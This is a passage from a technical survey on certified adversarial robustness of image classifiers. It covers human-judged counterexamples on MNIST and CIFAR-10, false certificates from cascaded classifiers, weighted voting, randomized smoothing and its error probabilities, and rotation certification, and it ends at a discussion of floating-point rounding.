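| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.03 | 30 | 310 | 518 | 68 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.05 | 33 | 551 | 160 | 182 |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.03 | 16 | 297 | 402 | 125 |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.05 | 14 | 493 | 102 | 231 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 0.03 | 12 | 603 | 14 | 38 |
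| CIFAR-10, deep | 0.03 | 18 | 673 | 10 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 0.03 | 45 | 880 | 13 | 62 |

Across all networks, 5.7% of the MNIST counterexamples and 3.4% of the CIFAR-10 counterexamples were visually justified. The paper's own figures of 6.9% and 1.95% match only the first row for each data set.

Afzal and colleagues then checked those two rows by eye. For MNIST, they reclassified 13 of the 48 justified counterexamples as genuine and 44 of the 647 genuine ones as justified, which left 79 of 695 (11.4%) visually justified. (The paper states 12.86%, but its figure of 88.63% for the genuine share implies 11.4%.) For CIFAR-10, the justified count rose from 12 to 35 of 615 (5.7%). The stand-in networks had missed more than half of the justified counterexamples in both cases, so the justified counts in the other rows are probably too low as well.

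A radius of 0.03 lets each pixel change by about eight grey levels out of 256, which is too little to turn a clear 0 into a 6. In the examples that Afzal and colleagues show, the original image already resembled both digits.

An alternative property lets the network give any label that the stand-in networks consider reasonable for the original image. When this property was tested on the two-layer MNIST network at radius 0.03, visually justified counterexamples fell from 79 to 22, but certified images rose only from 294 to 307, while genuine counterexamples rose from 616 to 660. On balance, 44 of the 57 justified counterexamples that disappeared were replaced by a genuine one elsewhere in the ball. The network usually did have a fault near these images, but the certifier had returned a harmless image first.

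Afzal and colleagues conclude that the usual property is too strict and can prevent a certifier from approving a trustworthy network. Their counts support this for about 13 of 993 images. But if the original image could be a 1 or a 7, the looser property allows the network to classify any image in the ball as a 7, even one that clearly shows a 1.

### Altered digits that certified networks ignore

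Tramèr and colleagues experimented on the opposite failure, in which people change their label and the network does not. Their program rotated, shifted, slanted and resized MNIST training images of another class to find a close match to the original digit. It then changed each pixel of the original by at most ε to bring it closer to that match. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an editor that enforced the same limit.

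Forty people labelled these images, which were mixed with unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters gave the image the same new label. At ε = 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of its images and the researcher on 26%. At ε = 0.4, the rates were 37% for the program and 88% for the researcher.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network from earlier work that had certificates at ε = 0.4 for 87% of the MNIST test images. On the program's 100 images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade images it agreed with people on 12%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Tramèr and colleagues call the proof behind the certificates "mathematically correct" but say it does not deliver 87% robust accuracy. A person designed the handmade images to cause this failure, so the 12% doesn't estimate the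 error rate over the whole ball.

Training for robustness made networks fail more often to recognize that an alteration had changed an image's class. Among the ε = 0.3 alterations that changed the label people gave an image, an ordinary network agreed with the new label on 33%, and a network trained against attacks of that size agreed on none. Even training for radii below 0.1 had some of this effect.

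Tramèr and colleagues use a simple model to show how a network can be too robust and still score well on test data. Suppose the correct label is the sign of a feature x₁, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second feature x₂ is 1 or −1 and has the same sign as x₁ in nearly all the collected data, though not in general. A network that uses only x₂ is almost always right on test data, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its output. But a change slightly larger than 0.5 to x₁ can reverse the correct label while the network's output stays the same. MNIST may contain features like x₂ because its digits are so uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST but would be a poor predictor for handwriting in general.

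In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with an MNIST network. Training the network against attacks at ε = 0.3 raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to 88.9%, but reduced its agreement with people on Tramèr and colleagues' handmade images from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of altered image gave 79.0% accuracy under attack and 71.0% agreement. This combined training required labels from ten people, because the earlier program often assigned wrong labels.

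### Colour photographs at the usual radius

MNIST radii are unusually large, so it was unclear how far the problem extended to other images. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small changes to photographs can strongly alter what people see if the changes are found using a robustly trained network. Changes found using ordinary networks did not have this effect.

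In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked CIFAR-10 images within the usual radius of 8/255. Their best network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network misclassified. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their label. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same class as the network. These images make up about 11% of the network's errors, close to the share of visually justified counterexamples that Afzal and colleagues found when they checked MNIST by hand.

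If people had labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would have been about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately predicted that networks' accuracy would level off near 90%, however much computing power was used to train them. The agreement is suggestive, but the human figure is based on only three raters, who came from the research team and so were not very independent.

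A ball that crosses a class boundary also limits certified accuracy. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the correct label changes at 0. A classifier that switches labels at 0 is always right, but no sound certifier can certify it at radius 0.1 for the 10% of inputs within 0.1 of the boundary. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimate that this kind of overlap limits certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67.49% at radius 2/255. The best published result they cite is 62.84%.

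This seems to conflict with the finding that images of different classes lie well apart. Zhang and Sun reply that the labels are uncertain, since people who relabelled CIFAR-10 disagreed on over a third of the images. But their limit depends on a smoothed estimate of how images are distributed across 3,072 pixel values, and smoothing alone can create overlap between classes. The 67.49% is therefore a rough estimate, not a proven upper limit.

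Zhang and Sun also point out that the usual measure of certified accuracy checks whether labels in the ball are consistent, not whether they are correct. When they sampled neighbouring images and required correct labels for those too, the score of their CIFAR-10 network fell from 60.12% to 54.26%, and the score of a network that classifies pictures of clothing fell from 73.78% to 41.66%. These scores depend on how many neighbours they sampled.

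### Smaller balls

A single radius below ε\*(x) for every test image would keep other classes out of the balls, but it would have to be small enough for the most ambiguous image. The certificates would then not cover larger, harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues give an example from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the picture by a Euclidean distance of 19, and so does adding random noise that people barely notice. Any ball around the goldfinch picture that is large enough to include all such noise also includes the pineapple picture.

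The distance between classes in a data set does not reliably give a safe radius. For MNIST, it would allow any radius below 0.44, yet people changed their labels for most of the handmade images at a radius of 0.4. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) tested whether such a distance could guide training. The best training radius was about twice the measured distance on two-dimensional data and less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10.

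With a separate radius for each image, a clear digit could have a larger ball than an ambiguous one. But finding ε\*(x) for each image would require knowing the correct labels of the images around it. Certified accuracy would also no longer refer to a single radius, so results would be harder to compare. No choice of radius solves the goldfinch problem, because the noise and the pineapple are equally far from the same photograph.

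### Expert review and other properties

Experts can sort counterexamples by inspecting them, but a "holds" answer comes with no image to inspect. Someone has to search for images of another class to find out whether the certificate covers any, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Their benchmark would no longer test those 727 cases, even though the balls around the same originals may also contain images that the network plainly gets wrong. Afzal and colleagues' counts show that this is common.

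Another option is to require the correct label on most of the ball instead of all of it. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) proves that class overlap then matters only within a much smaller ball. However, a network could meet this requirement and still misclassify a few rare images, which are the ones an attacker looks for.

### Sets defined by meaning

Some researchers replace the ball with a model of what real inputs look like. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) checks how confident a digit classifier is on inputs restricted by an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct digits. The counterexamples looked like digits, whereas those found without the restriction were often random noise. *VeriFlow* (2024) makes a similar comparison using a model of how likely each image is, and its counterexamples show digits that the classifier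 labels reasonably but too confidently.

Such a set can miss real inputs, as the runway generator's could, and a generator can also give an image the wrong label. Fijalkow and Gupta asked five people to rate 100 generated digits. Four were unrecognisable or looked like a different digit from the intended one, so a classifier that matches human judgement should score about 96% on this generator's images.

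Ideally, the examined set would contain exactly the images that people would label the same way as the original. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that defines such a set is as hard as the classification task itself. Under such a measure, every image of the same class is closer to the original than any image of another class. Given one labelled example per class, a program could then label any new image correctly by finding the closest example.

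## Cascaded classifiers: sound parts, unsound whole

In the earlier cases, a correct certificate could mislead because it covered the wrong inputs. A certificate that covers the right inputs can still mislead if it describes the wrong classifier. This happens in a cascade, which combines several networks, each with its own certifier. The cascade tries the networks in a fixed order, and the first one whose certifier returns "holds" at the input supplies both the label and the certificate. If no certifier returns "holds", the cascade uses the last network's label without a certificate.

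Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) used cascades in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* because training for certifiability pushed so many weights to zero that larger networks gained little from their size. They trained a sequence of networks, each on only the images that the earlier ones could not certify. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the cascade appeared to lower the error rate from 46.1% to 36.4%, and they presented the lower figure as an upper bound on the error under any attack within the radius. The error rate on unaltered images rose from 31.7% to 35.9%.

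*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang et al., 2022) proved that a cascade's certificates can be false even when every network in it has a sound certifier.

### A counterexample on a line

Suppose the inputs are points on a line and the radius ε is 1. Model 0 labels x red if x is above 0 and blue otherwise, and its certifier returns "holds" only if x is more than 1 away from the boundary at 0. Model 1 labels everything blue, and its certifier always returns "holds". Both certifiers are sound.

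| x | Model 0 | Model 1 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | red, "unknown" | blue, "holds" | blue, "holds" |
| 1.1 | red, "holds" | blue, "holds" | red, "holds" |

The two inputs are only 0.2 apart, so each lies in the other's ball, and both of the cascade's certificates are false.

The cascade outputs blue for x ≤ 1 and red for x > 1, and it certifies every point on the line. The certificates are false for 0 < x ≤ 2. Any classifier that uses two labels on a line must have a boundary somewhere, and no sound certifier can return "holds" right next to it.

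With the order reversed, model 1 always goes first, so the cascade labels everything blue and all its certificates are true. Some cascades are therefore sound, but knowing that the individual certifiers are sound isn't enough to tell which ones.

### Where the argument fails

Mangal and colleagues call a method of combining classifiers "soundness-preserving" if the combination is sound whenever all its members are. The counterexample proves that cascading is not soundness-preserving.

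Let s(x) be the number of the model that the cascade chooses at x, and F_i(x) the label that model i gives. The certificate at x proves that

F_s(x)(x′) = F_s(x)(x) for every x′ in the ball around x.

But at x′ the cascade outputs the label of model s(x′), which may be a different model. In the example, model 1 outputs blue everywhere within 1 of 0.9, but the cascade's label changes because the cascade switches to model 0 once x passes 1.

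Applying the chain rule for set approximations to a cascade requires treating the certifiers as steps too and bounding their answers over the whole ball, because those answers affect the cascade's labels. If model 0 had a weaker certifier that returned "holds" only at distances above 3, the cascade's label at x = 2 would change from red to blue, although neither model had changed. With a time-limited certifier, the label could depend on the computer's speed.

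A cascade of certifiers that all examine the same network doesn't have this problem. *Cascading Robustness Verification*, by Maleki and colleagues, gives an example on MNIST. A slow certifier based on semidefinite programming, which uses a tighter relaxation than linear methods do, certified 22% of the images in 156 minutes. Trying a linear relaxation first raised this to 36% and cut the time to 72 minutes. The certified share rose because the slow solver sometimes failed to converge on images that the linear method could certify.

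*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) applies the same idea to one competing class at a time. For one picture of an 8 that Maleki and colleagues tested, a loose relaxation ruled out every wrong digit except 2, and a tighter one ruled out 2 as well. A class-by-class cascade would need the tighter relaxation, which takes more computation, only for the digit 2. The combined result would still be sound, because each partial proof concerns the same network and the same ball. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) similarly calculates several certified radii for one model and keeps the largest.

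### False certificates in trained cascades

Mangal and colleagues tested 15 of the cascades that Wong and colleagues trained and released, each with two to seven networks. They searched the ball around each test image for an input that the cascade labels differently. The table shows eight of the results. The false-certificate column gives the share of correctly classified and certified images for which the search succeeded.

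| Cascade | Radius | Best member, certified accuracy | Cascade, claimed certified accuracy | Cascade, accuracy under attack | False certificates found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, exact training | 0.1 (ℓ∞) | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% | 88.71% |
| MNIST, small | 0.3 (ℓ∞) | 56.21% | 65.41% | 7.67% | 88.87% |
| MNIST, small | 1.58 (Euclidean) | 43.34% | 74.66% | 45.73% | 40.93% |
| MNIST, large | 1.58 (Euclidean) | 43.96% | 74.50% | 35.81% | 51.95% |
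| CIFAR-10, small | 2/255 (ℓ∞) | 46.43% | 56.65% | 50.13% | 11.51% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 2/255 (ℓ∞) | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% | 10.47% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 16.04% | 20.83% | 17.15% | 17.67% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 36/255 (Euclidean) | 50.26% | 58.72% | 57.17% | 2.70% |

In the first row, the cascade's claimed certified accuracy was 96.33% (97% in the paper's abstract), but its accuracy under attack was 11.17%. Its best member, used alone, had a valid certified accuracy of 95.54%, so cascading raised the claimed figure by less than one percentage point and removed most of the actual robustness.

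Since a search can miss inputs, there may be even more false certificates. For the MNIST cascade at radius 0.3, a slower version of the attack reduced accuracy from 7.67% to 4.93%.

Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade is "almost always" less robust than its best member, but their table shows this for only seven of the 15 cascades, all on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, every cascade's accuracy under attack was higher than its best member's certified accuracy. Those cascades may be more robust than their members, although their certificates don't prove it.

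The test did not cover the headline result of Wong and colleagues, the drop from 46.1% to 36.4%, because the released version of that cascade contained only one network. But the 36.4% figure rests on the same invalid argument, so it isn't a proven bound either. Their results for single networks are unaffected.

### A cascade with a weaker guarantee

Mangal and colleagues also criticise a cascade in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022). Each of its networks labels an input only if that label is constant over the ball around the input, and otherwise abstains. If used to certify individual inputs, this cascade would have the same flaw. But Blum and colleagues' theorem is about averages. It limits how often an input drawn from a given distribution can be changed within ε so that the cascade fails.

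The theorem relies on the fact that a robust network can take over at x′ with a different label only if it already disagrees at x with the network chosen there. This is because a network that is robust at x′ gives x and x′ the same label, since x lies in the ball around x′. If the two networks disagree at x, one of them must be wrong there. In the example on the line, the models disagree at 0.9 itself. If each network rarely makes mistakes on the inputs that the earlier ones leave to it, harmful takeovers are also rare.

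Each network must also be robust at radius 2ε on a share β of the inputs that reach it. A network that is robust at 2ε around x is robust at ε around every point within ε of x, so it does not abstain at any of those points and the cascade never uses a later network there. Blum and colleagues prove that robustness at ε alone is not always enough when β is one half.

If each of T networks has an error rate of at most e on the inputs left to it, the cascade fails on at most this share of inputs:

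e/β + (1 − β)^T

For example, a cascade of 30 networks, each robust on only 10% of its inputs and with an error rate of 0.5%, fails on at most 9.2% of inputs. The CIFAR-10 networks of Wong and colleagues are far less accurate, so the theorem guarantees little about their cascades. The theorem also assumes that a program can tell exactly when a network's label is constant over a ball. With a sound but incomplete certifier, a network might abstain where it is robust, and the bound might no longer hold.

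### Voting

Mangal and colleagues propose weighted voting as a sound alternative that, like a cascade, uses only each member's label and certifier result at the input. Each member has a fixed weight, and the weights add up to 1. The label with the most votes wins, whether or not the members voting for it are certified. The ensemble certifies the winning label y only if, for every other label j,

certified votes for y > all uncertified votes + certified votes for j

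Certified members keep their labels everywhere in the ball, so y keeps at least its certified votes. Only uncertified members can change their votes, and in the worst case they all vote for the same rival. The inequality guarantees that y still wins in that case, so the certificate is sound.

Suppose five members have equal weights. Three are certified for "cat", one is certified for "dog", and one is uncertified. "Dog" can get at most two votes, so the ensemble certifies "cat". If one of the "cat" members lost its certificate, "cat" would have only two certified votes and "dog" could get up to three, so the ensemble would have to return "unknown" even though "cat" still had the most votes.

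In the example on the line, equal weights give a tie at both 0.9 and 1.1, so the ensemble certifies neither point. It certifies only points below −1, where both models are certified for blue.

Voting can certify more inputs than any single member. In a thought experiment by Mangal and colleagues, three equally weighted members are each correct and certified on 50 out of 100 inputs. The first covers inputs 0–49, the second 25–74, and the third 0–24 and 50–74. Exactly two members cover each of the first 75 inputs, so the ensemble certifies 75. This is the maximum, because each certificate needs two members and the three cover 150 inputs in total, counting repeats. Voting would gain nothing if all three covered the same 50 inputs, and the ensemble doesn't certify inputs that only one member covers.

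Real ensembles have not achieved this balance. Mangal and colleagues found that voting never beat the best member of the ensembles they trained or reused. With equal weights, the networks from Wong and colleagues' cascades certified between 0.01% and 27% of the test images. Each later network had learned only from images that the earlier ones could not certify, so the networks' certified sets hardly overlapped. The certified sets of three networks trained separately on all the data overlapped so much that equal voting scored between 0.05 and 9 percentage points below the best member.

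Learning the weights from data mostly amounted to choosing one member. A member with more than half the total weight decides every vote, so the ensemble certifies exactly the inputs that this member certifies. Mangal and colleagues write that learned weights ensure the ensemble does at least as well as its best member, but their tables contain four exceptions, in which it does up to about four points worse. This is probably because the learned weights favoured a member that was not the best one on the test images.

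### Certifying the choice of model

A more direct repair is to certify the choice of model as well as the chosen model's label. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) does this in a system called ACES. A selector sends each input either to a robust network or to a more accurate one without guarantees. If the selector chooses the robust network everywhere within radius r₁ of an input, and that network's label is constant within r₂, the system's label is constant within the smaller radius. Inputs sent to the accurate network get no certificate.

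This rule gives a correct certificate for the example on the line. At x = 0.9, model 1's label never changes, but the cascade is certain to select model 1 only if x changes by at most 0.1. The rule therefore certifies the cascade's label as blue within 0.1 of this point, a tenth of the radius the cascade reported.

On ImageNet, ACES classified 80.0% of the unaltered pictures correctly and certified 28.2% as correct at a Euclidean radius of 1. The robust network alone reached 57.2% and 42.2%, and the accurate network alone classified 83.4% correctly with no certificates. ACES thus recovered most of the accuracy lost by the robust network but certified about a third fewer pictures. Both the selector and the robust network use randomized smoothing, which labels an input by majority vote over noisy copies and gives guarantees that hold with a stated probability. Since either guarantee can fail,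 Horváth and colleagues assign each half of the total error probability. If each were assigned the full amount, the combined certificate could fail up to twice as often as stated.

Another option is to average the members' scores and certify the result as one large network. This avoids switching between models, but the certifier needs access to the members' internals or has to run them many times. *CEAR* (2026) combines an ensemble with smoothing and gives more weight to members that remain reliable under heavy noise. As with averaging, the smoothing certificate is valid only if its proof applies to the combined output.

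In general, sound components are not enough. The rule that joins them needs its own soundness proof, and the resulting guarantee may be weaker than any component's. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, gives such a rule for systems that process a language model's output in several stages. Stage i tolerates a change of up to mᵢ in its input, and stage j can amplify a change by a factor of up to gⱼ. The change that the whole pipeline tolerates at its input is then

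B = min over i of mᵢ / (g₁ · g₂ · … · gᵢ₋₁)

With tolerances of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9 and amplification factors of 2 and 3 for the first two stages, the three terms are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.15. So the pipeline tolerates a change of only 0.15, although each stage on its own tolerates at least 0.4. Koomullil confirmed the rule for two stages with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. The version for any number of stages has a formal statement, but the proof assistant has not yet checked it.

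## Randomized smoothing: certificates that hold with stated probability

Most of the certifiers described so far analyse a network's weights, so they struggle with very large networks. Randomized smoothing, which ACES used for its certificates, only needs to run the network on noisy copies of a picture and take a majority vote. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee for this method and applied it to ImageNet, which no other certified defence could handle at the time. However, each certificate has a small probability of being false.

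### From noisy votes to a radius

Let f be the original network, or base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Suppose f gives noisy copies of x the label A with probability p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g returns A for every picture within a Euclidean distance of

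R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because a standard normal variable has a 90% chance of falling below 1.28. Users usually set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If an attacker changes x by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. Among all networks with the same p_A, the probability of A falls most for the one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The probability is at least this high for every other network with the same p_A, so the theorem holds without any assumptions about f.

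Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it. It classifies 100 noisy copies of the input and picks the most frequent label, then classifies 100,000 new copies and counts how often that label appears. It uses the count to compute a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α, usually 0.001. If the bound is not above one half, the certifier returns "unknown".

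Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat". The lower bound is 0.897, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.265, or about 0.63. If the certifier had run only 100 copies and 90 had been labeled "cat", the bound would be 0.775 and the radius 0.38.

### The smoothed classifier and the original network

The certificate applies to g, not to f. In an example that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter use for another purpose, the input is a single number, σ is 1, and f labels everything between −0.61 and 0.61 blue and everything else red. At x = 0, the noisy copies land in the blue region only 46% of the time, so g returns red, with a certified radius of 0.1. But f labels every point within that radius blue, including x = 0.

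A user who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy g, which Yang and colleagues note can take up to 10,000 runs of the network per picture. The program estimates g's label from a limited number of noisy copies. It abstains if the vote is too close, and the probability that it returns a label different from g's is at most α. If the certificate and one later prediction each have an α of 0.001, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 0.002.

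An attacker can also make the program abstain by finding a picture just inside the certified radius where the vote is nearly tied. The certificate still holds, but the user gets no label.

### What the error rate promises

For any network and any input, the probability that the certifier issues a false certificate is at most α. This probability is over the random noise that the certifier draws.

Once the certifier has drawn its noise, the certificate is either true or false. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that a confidence interval guarantees nothing about an individual estimate after it has been computed. The failure probability α also does not limit the share of issued certificates that are false. With α = 0.001, if g were not robust on any of 10,000 pictures, up to ten on average could still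 receive certificates, all of them false.

The guarantee also holds only if the user accepts the first result. Someone who reran the certifier 1,000 times on a picture where g isn't robust, and accepted any "holds" result, would have up to a 63% chance of getting a false certificate.

### How errors accumulate

With α = 0.001 and 10,000 inputs, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten. If every input had the full error probability and the errors were independent, at least one false certificate would be almost certain. To keep the chance of any false certificate to at most 0.001, the user can divide α by the number of inputs, giving 10⁻⁷ each. In the cat example, this shrinks the radius only slightly, from 0.632 to 0.627.

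For one fixed radius, the actual number of false certificates is probably far below ten. To certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, the certifier must show that p_A is above 0.841. An input whose true p_A is 0.835 has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing this test. Only inputs very close to the threshold have an error probability near α.

Certified accuracy needs a correction too, since some of the certificates it counts may be false. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter report an "approximate" figure and prove a formula for converting it into a lower bound. They certified 43% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.5. By their formula, the true figure for these images is at least 42.8%, with 99.9% confidence. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of 500 images at the same radius, which the formula corrects to at least 48.0%.

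The chance of error also accumulates when a certifier tests the same input repeatedly. Suppose 100,000 copies are slightly too few and the user wants to draw more. Voráček explains that the first test has already used up all of α, so a second would push the total above α. A confidence sequence avoids this by giving bounds that all hold at once, with total error probability α. In one version, the certifier updates its bound only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and it allots α/(k(k + 1)) to the update at 2ᵏ copies. These shares, α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, add up to α. The certifier can continue when the result is close, or stop after a few copies when it is clear.

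### Whether smoothing is sound

Yang and colleagues call smoothing-based analyses "inherently unsound" because false certificates are possible. This is correct if soundness means that every "holds" verdict is correct, since no finite number of samples rules out a false certificate. They consider this uncertainty undesirable in safety-critical uses such as driving.

People who use smoothing treat the stated error probability as part of the guarantee. Voráček writes the claim as "with probability at least 1 − α, robust radius is at least r" and calls such guarantees formal. The survey by Li, Xie and Li also counts a method as verification if it is correct with a stated probability.

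The two sides agree on the mathematics, so much of the dispute is about the word "sound". "Probabilistically sound" would be accurate if the author also gives α and says whether it applies to one input or to the whole test set. Smoothing offers much more than ordinary random testing because α limits the chance of a false certificate for any network. In the two-neuron example, the chance that ten random inputs missed the violation depended on the unknown size of the bad region.

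Reducing α to one in a billion still leaves a radius of about 0.62 in the cat example, so the size of α is a weak objection to smoothing. A better reason for caution is that α is valid only if the noise is random and independent, nobody reruns the test until it passes, and the program calculates correctly, which rounding can prevent. An attacker who can submit many pictures for certification could also search for one that receives a false certificate. A deterministic certifier with a correct proof and program does not issue false certificates.

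### Why robust inputs can fail

Smoothing is also incomplete, partly because a finite sample can never prove that p_A is 1. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to 3.81σ. The table shows Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with this limit added in the last column.

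| σ | Accuracy without attack | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% | 3.81 |

All the zeros are at radii above the limit, so they don't show that g fails there. More noise raises the limit but makes the pictures harder to classify. More samples help only slowly, as a radius of 5σ would take at least 24 million copies. (The paper's main ImageNet table lists 19% at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5, which is above the limit of 1.91. The appendix gives the same figure for σ = 1.)

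The standard confidence bound is also more conservative than necessary, because for most values of p_A it fails with probability below α. Voráček adds a random number to the calculation so that the bound fails with probability exactly α, which gives larger radii on average.

Setting p_B to 1 − p_A can reduce the certified radius much more. If p_A is 0.6 and no other label has a probability above 0.1, the simplified formula gives a radius of 0.13 for σ = 0.5, while the full formula gives 0.38. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found that the remaining votes usually go to a single runner-up, which makes the reduction small. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) presents the full formula and discusses confidence intervals for the individual class probabilities. A certifier that bounds p_A and p_B separately has to divide α between the two bounds.

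More sampling cannot remove the last source of incompleteness. In the red and blue example, g returns red everywhere on the line, so its true radius is infinite, but the formula certifies only 0.1. Another network with the same probabilities at x = 0 could change its label just beyond 0.1, so no method that uses only these probabilities can certify a larger radius.

### Covering a range of rotations

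A small Euclidean ball around an image usually contains only very slight rotations of it, because rotation changes many pixels. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) instead covers the curve of rotated images with many balls.

For some transformations, they can use the transformation itself as the noise. Blurring a picture twice with a Gaussian filter is the same as blurring it once by a larger amount, so they smooth over random amounts of blur and certify a range directly. This doesn't work for rotation, because interpolation makes two turns of 15 degrees differ from one turn of 30. For rotation they therefore add ordinary pixel noise and proceed as follows:

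1. Choose N evenly spaced angles in the range and rotate the picture by each.
2. Compute a bound M on the distance from any rotated picture in the range to the nearest of these N pictures.
3. Estimate a certified radius for the smoothed classifier at each of the N pictures.
4. Answer "holds" if all N pictures have the correct label and every radius is larger than M.

Every rotated picture is then inside a ball where g's label cannot change. Step 2 is deterministic. It measures distances at extra angles between the N chosen ones and adds a margin based on a Lipschitz constant, much as DeepG does for single pixels. This takes little compute because it doesn't require running the network. On CIFAR-10, computing M for 556 chosen angles, with 200 points per gap, took less than two seconds. The method also blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, so the missing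 corners of a rotated picture don't matter.

Step 3 is the probabilistic part. Li, Rimanic and colleagues allow a total error probability of 0.001 and divide it equally among the 556 angles, so each gets about 0.0000018. The probability that any of the lower bounds is too high is then at most 0.001. If each angle were allowed the full 0.001, that probability could be as high as 0.556.

The certificate doesn't need this division. If the certificate is false, some rotated picture gets a different label, so the true certified radius at the nearest chosen angle is at most M. The certifier can then return "holds" only if that angle passes by mistake, and the probability of that is at most the error probability for one angle. An error probability of 0.001 for each angle would therefore have been enough. Error probabilities add up when one mistaken success among several tests is enough for a false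 certificate, but not when every test has to succeed.

Error probabilities do add up within each angle, because the program saves time by testing the radius after every batch of noisy copies and moving on at the first success. For CIFAR-10, batches of 256 and a limit of 10,000 copies allow up to 40 tests per angle, each with the full error probability of 0.0000018. An angle that should fail could therefore pass with a probability of up to 0.00007. This is well below 0.001, so the stated guarantee holds, but only because the division among angles leaves room for the repeated tests. With a confidence sequence, the guarantee would not depend on that division.

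The next table gives results for 500 test pictures from each data set. Accuracy under attack is the lowest figure from the attacks tried.

| Data set | Rotation | TSS, certified | TSS, accuracy under attack | DeepG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±50° | 97.4% | 98.2% | at most 85.8% (±30°) |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 70.6% | 76.4% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 63.6% | 69.2% | 10.6% |
| ImageNet | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | not feasible |

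The gap between the two TSS columns is an upper bound on the share of images that are robust but that TSS failed to certify. For CIFAR-10 at ±30 degrees, this bound is 5.6% of the images. The comparison with DeepG is less direct because DeepG gives deterministic guarantees for an unsmoothed network, while TSS certifies a smoothed classifier.

On ImageNet, smoothing reduced accuracy on unrotated pictures to 46.2%, from 74.4% for an ordinary network. Under the strongest rotation attack tried, the ordinary network classified 37.0% of pictures correctly, almost the same share as TSS. The main benefit of TSS there is the certificate, since the ordinary network might do worse under a stronger attack.

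## Rounding errors: the certified function and the program that runs

The earlier cases treat a network as a function on real numbers. The program that runs the network uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits, so it rounds the result of almost every operation. A certificate that holds for the function can therefore fail for the program. The certifier is a program too, and its own rounding can lead it to a wrong answer about the function.

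### Sums that depend on order and precision

Computers usually store real numbers in 64 bits (float64) or 32 bits (float32). Float64 keeps 53 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ but only every second one just above that, so it cannot store 2⁵³ + 1. On a computer that rounds down,

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

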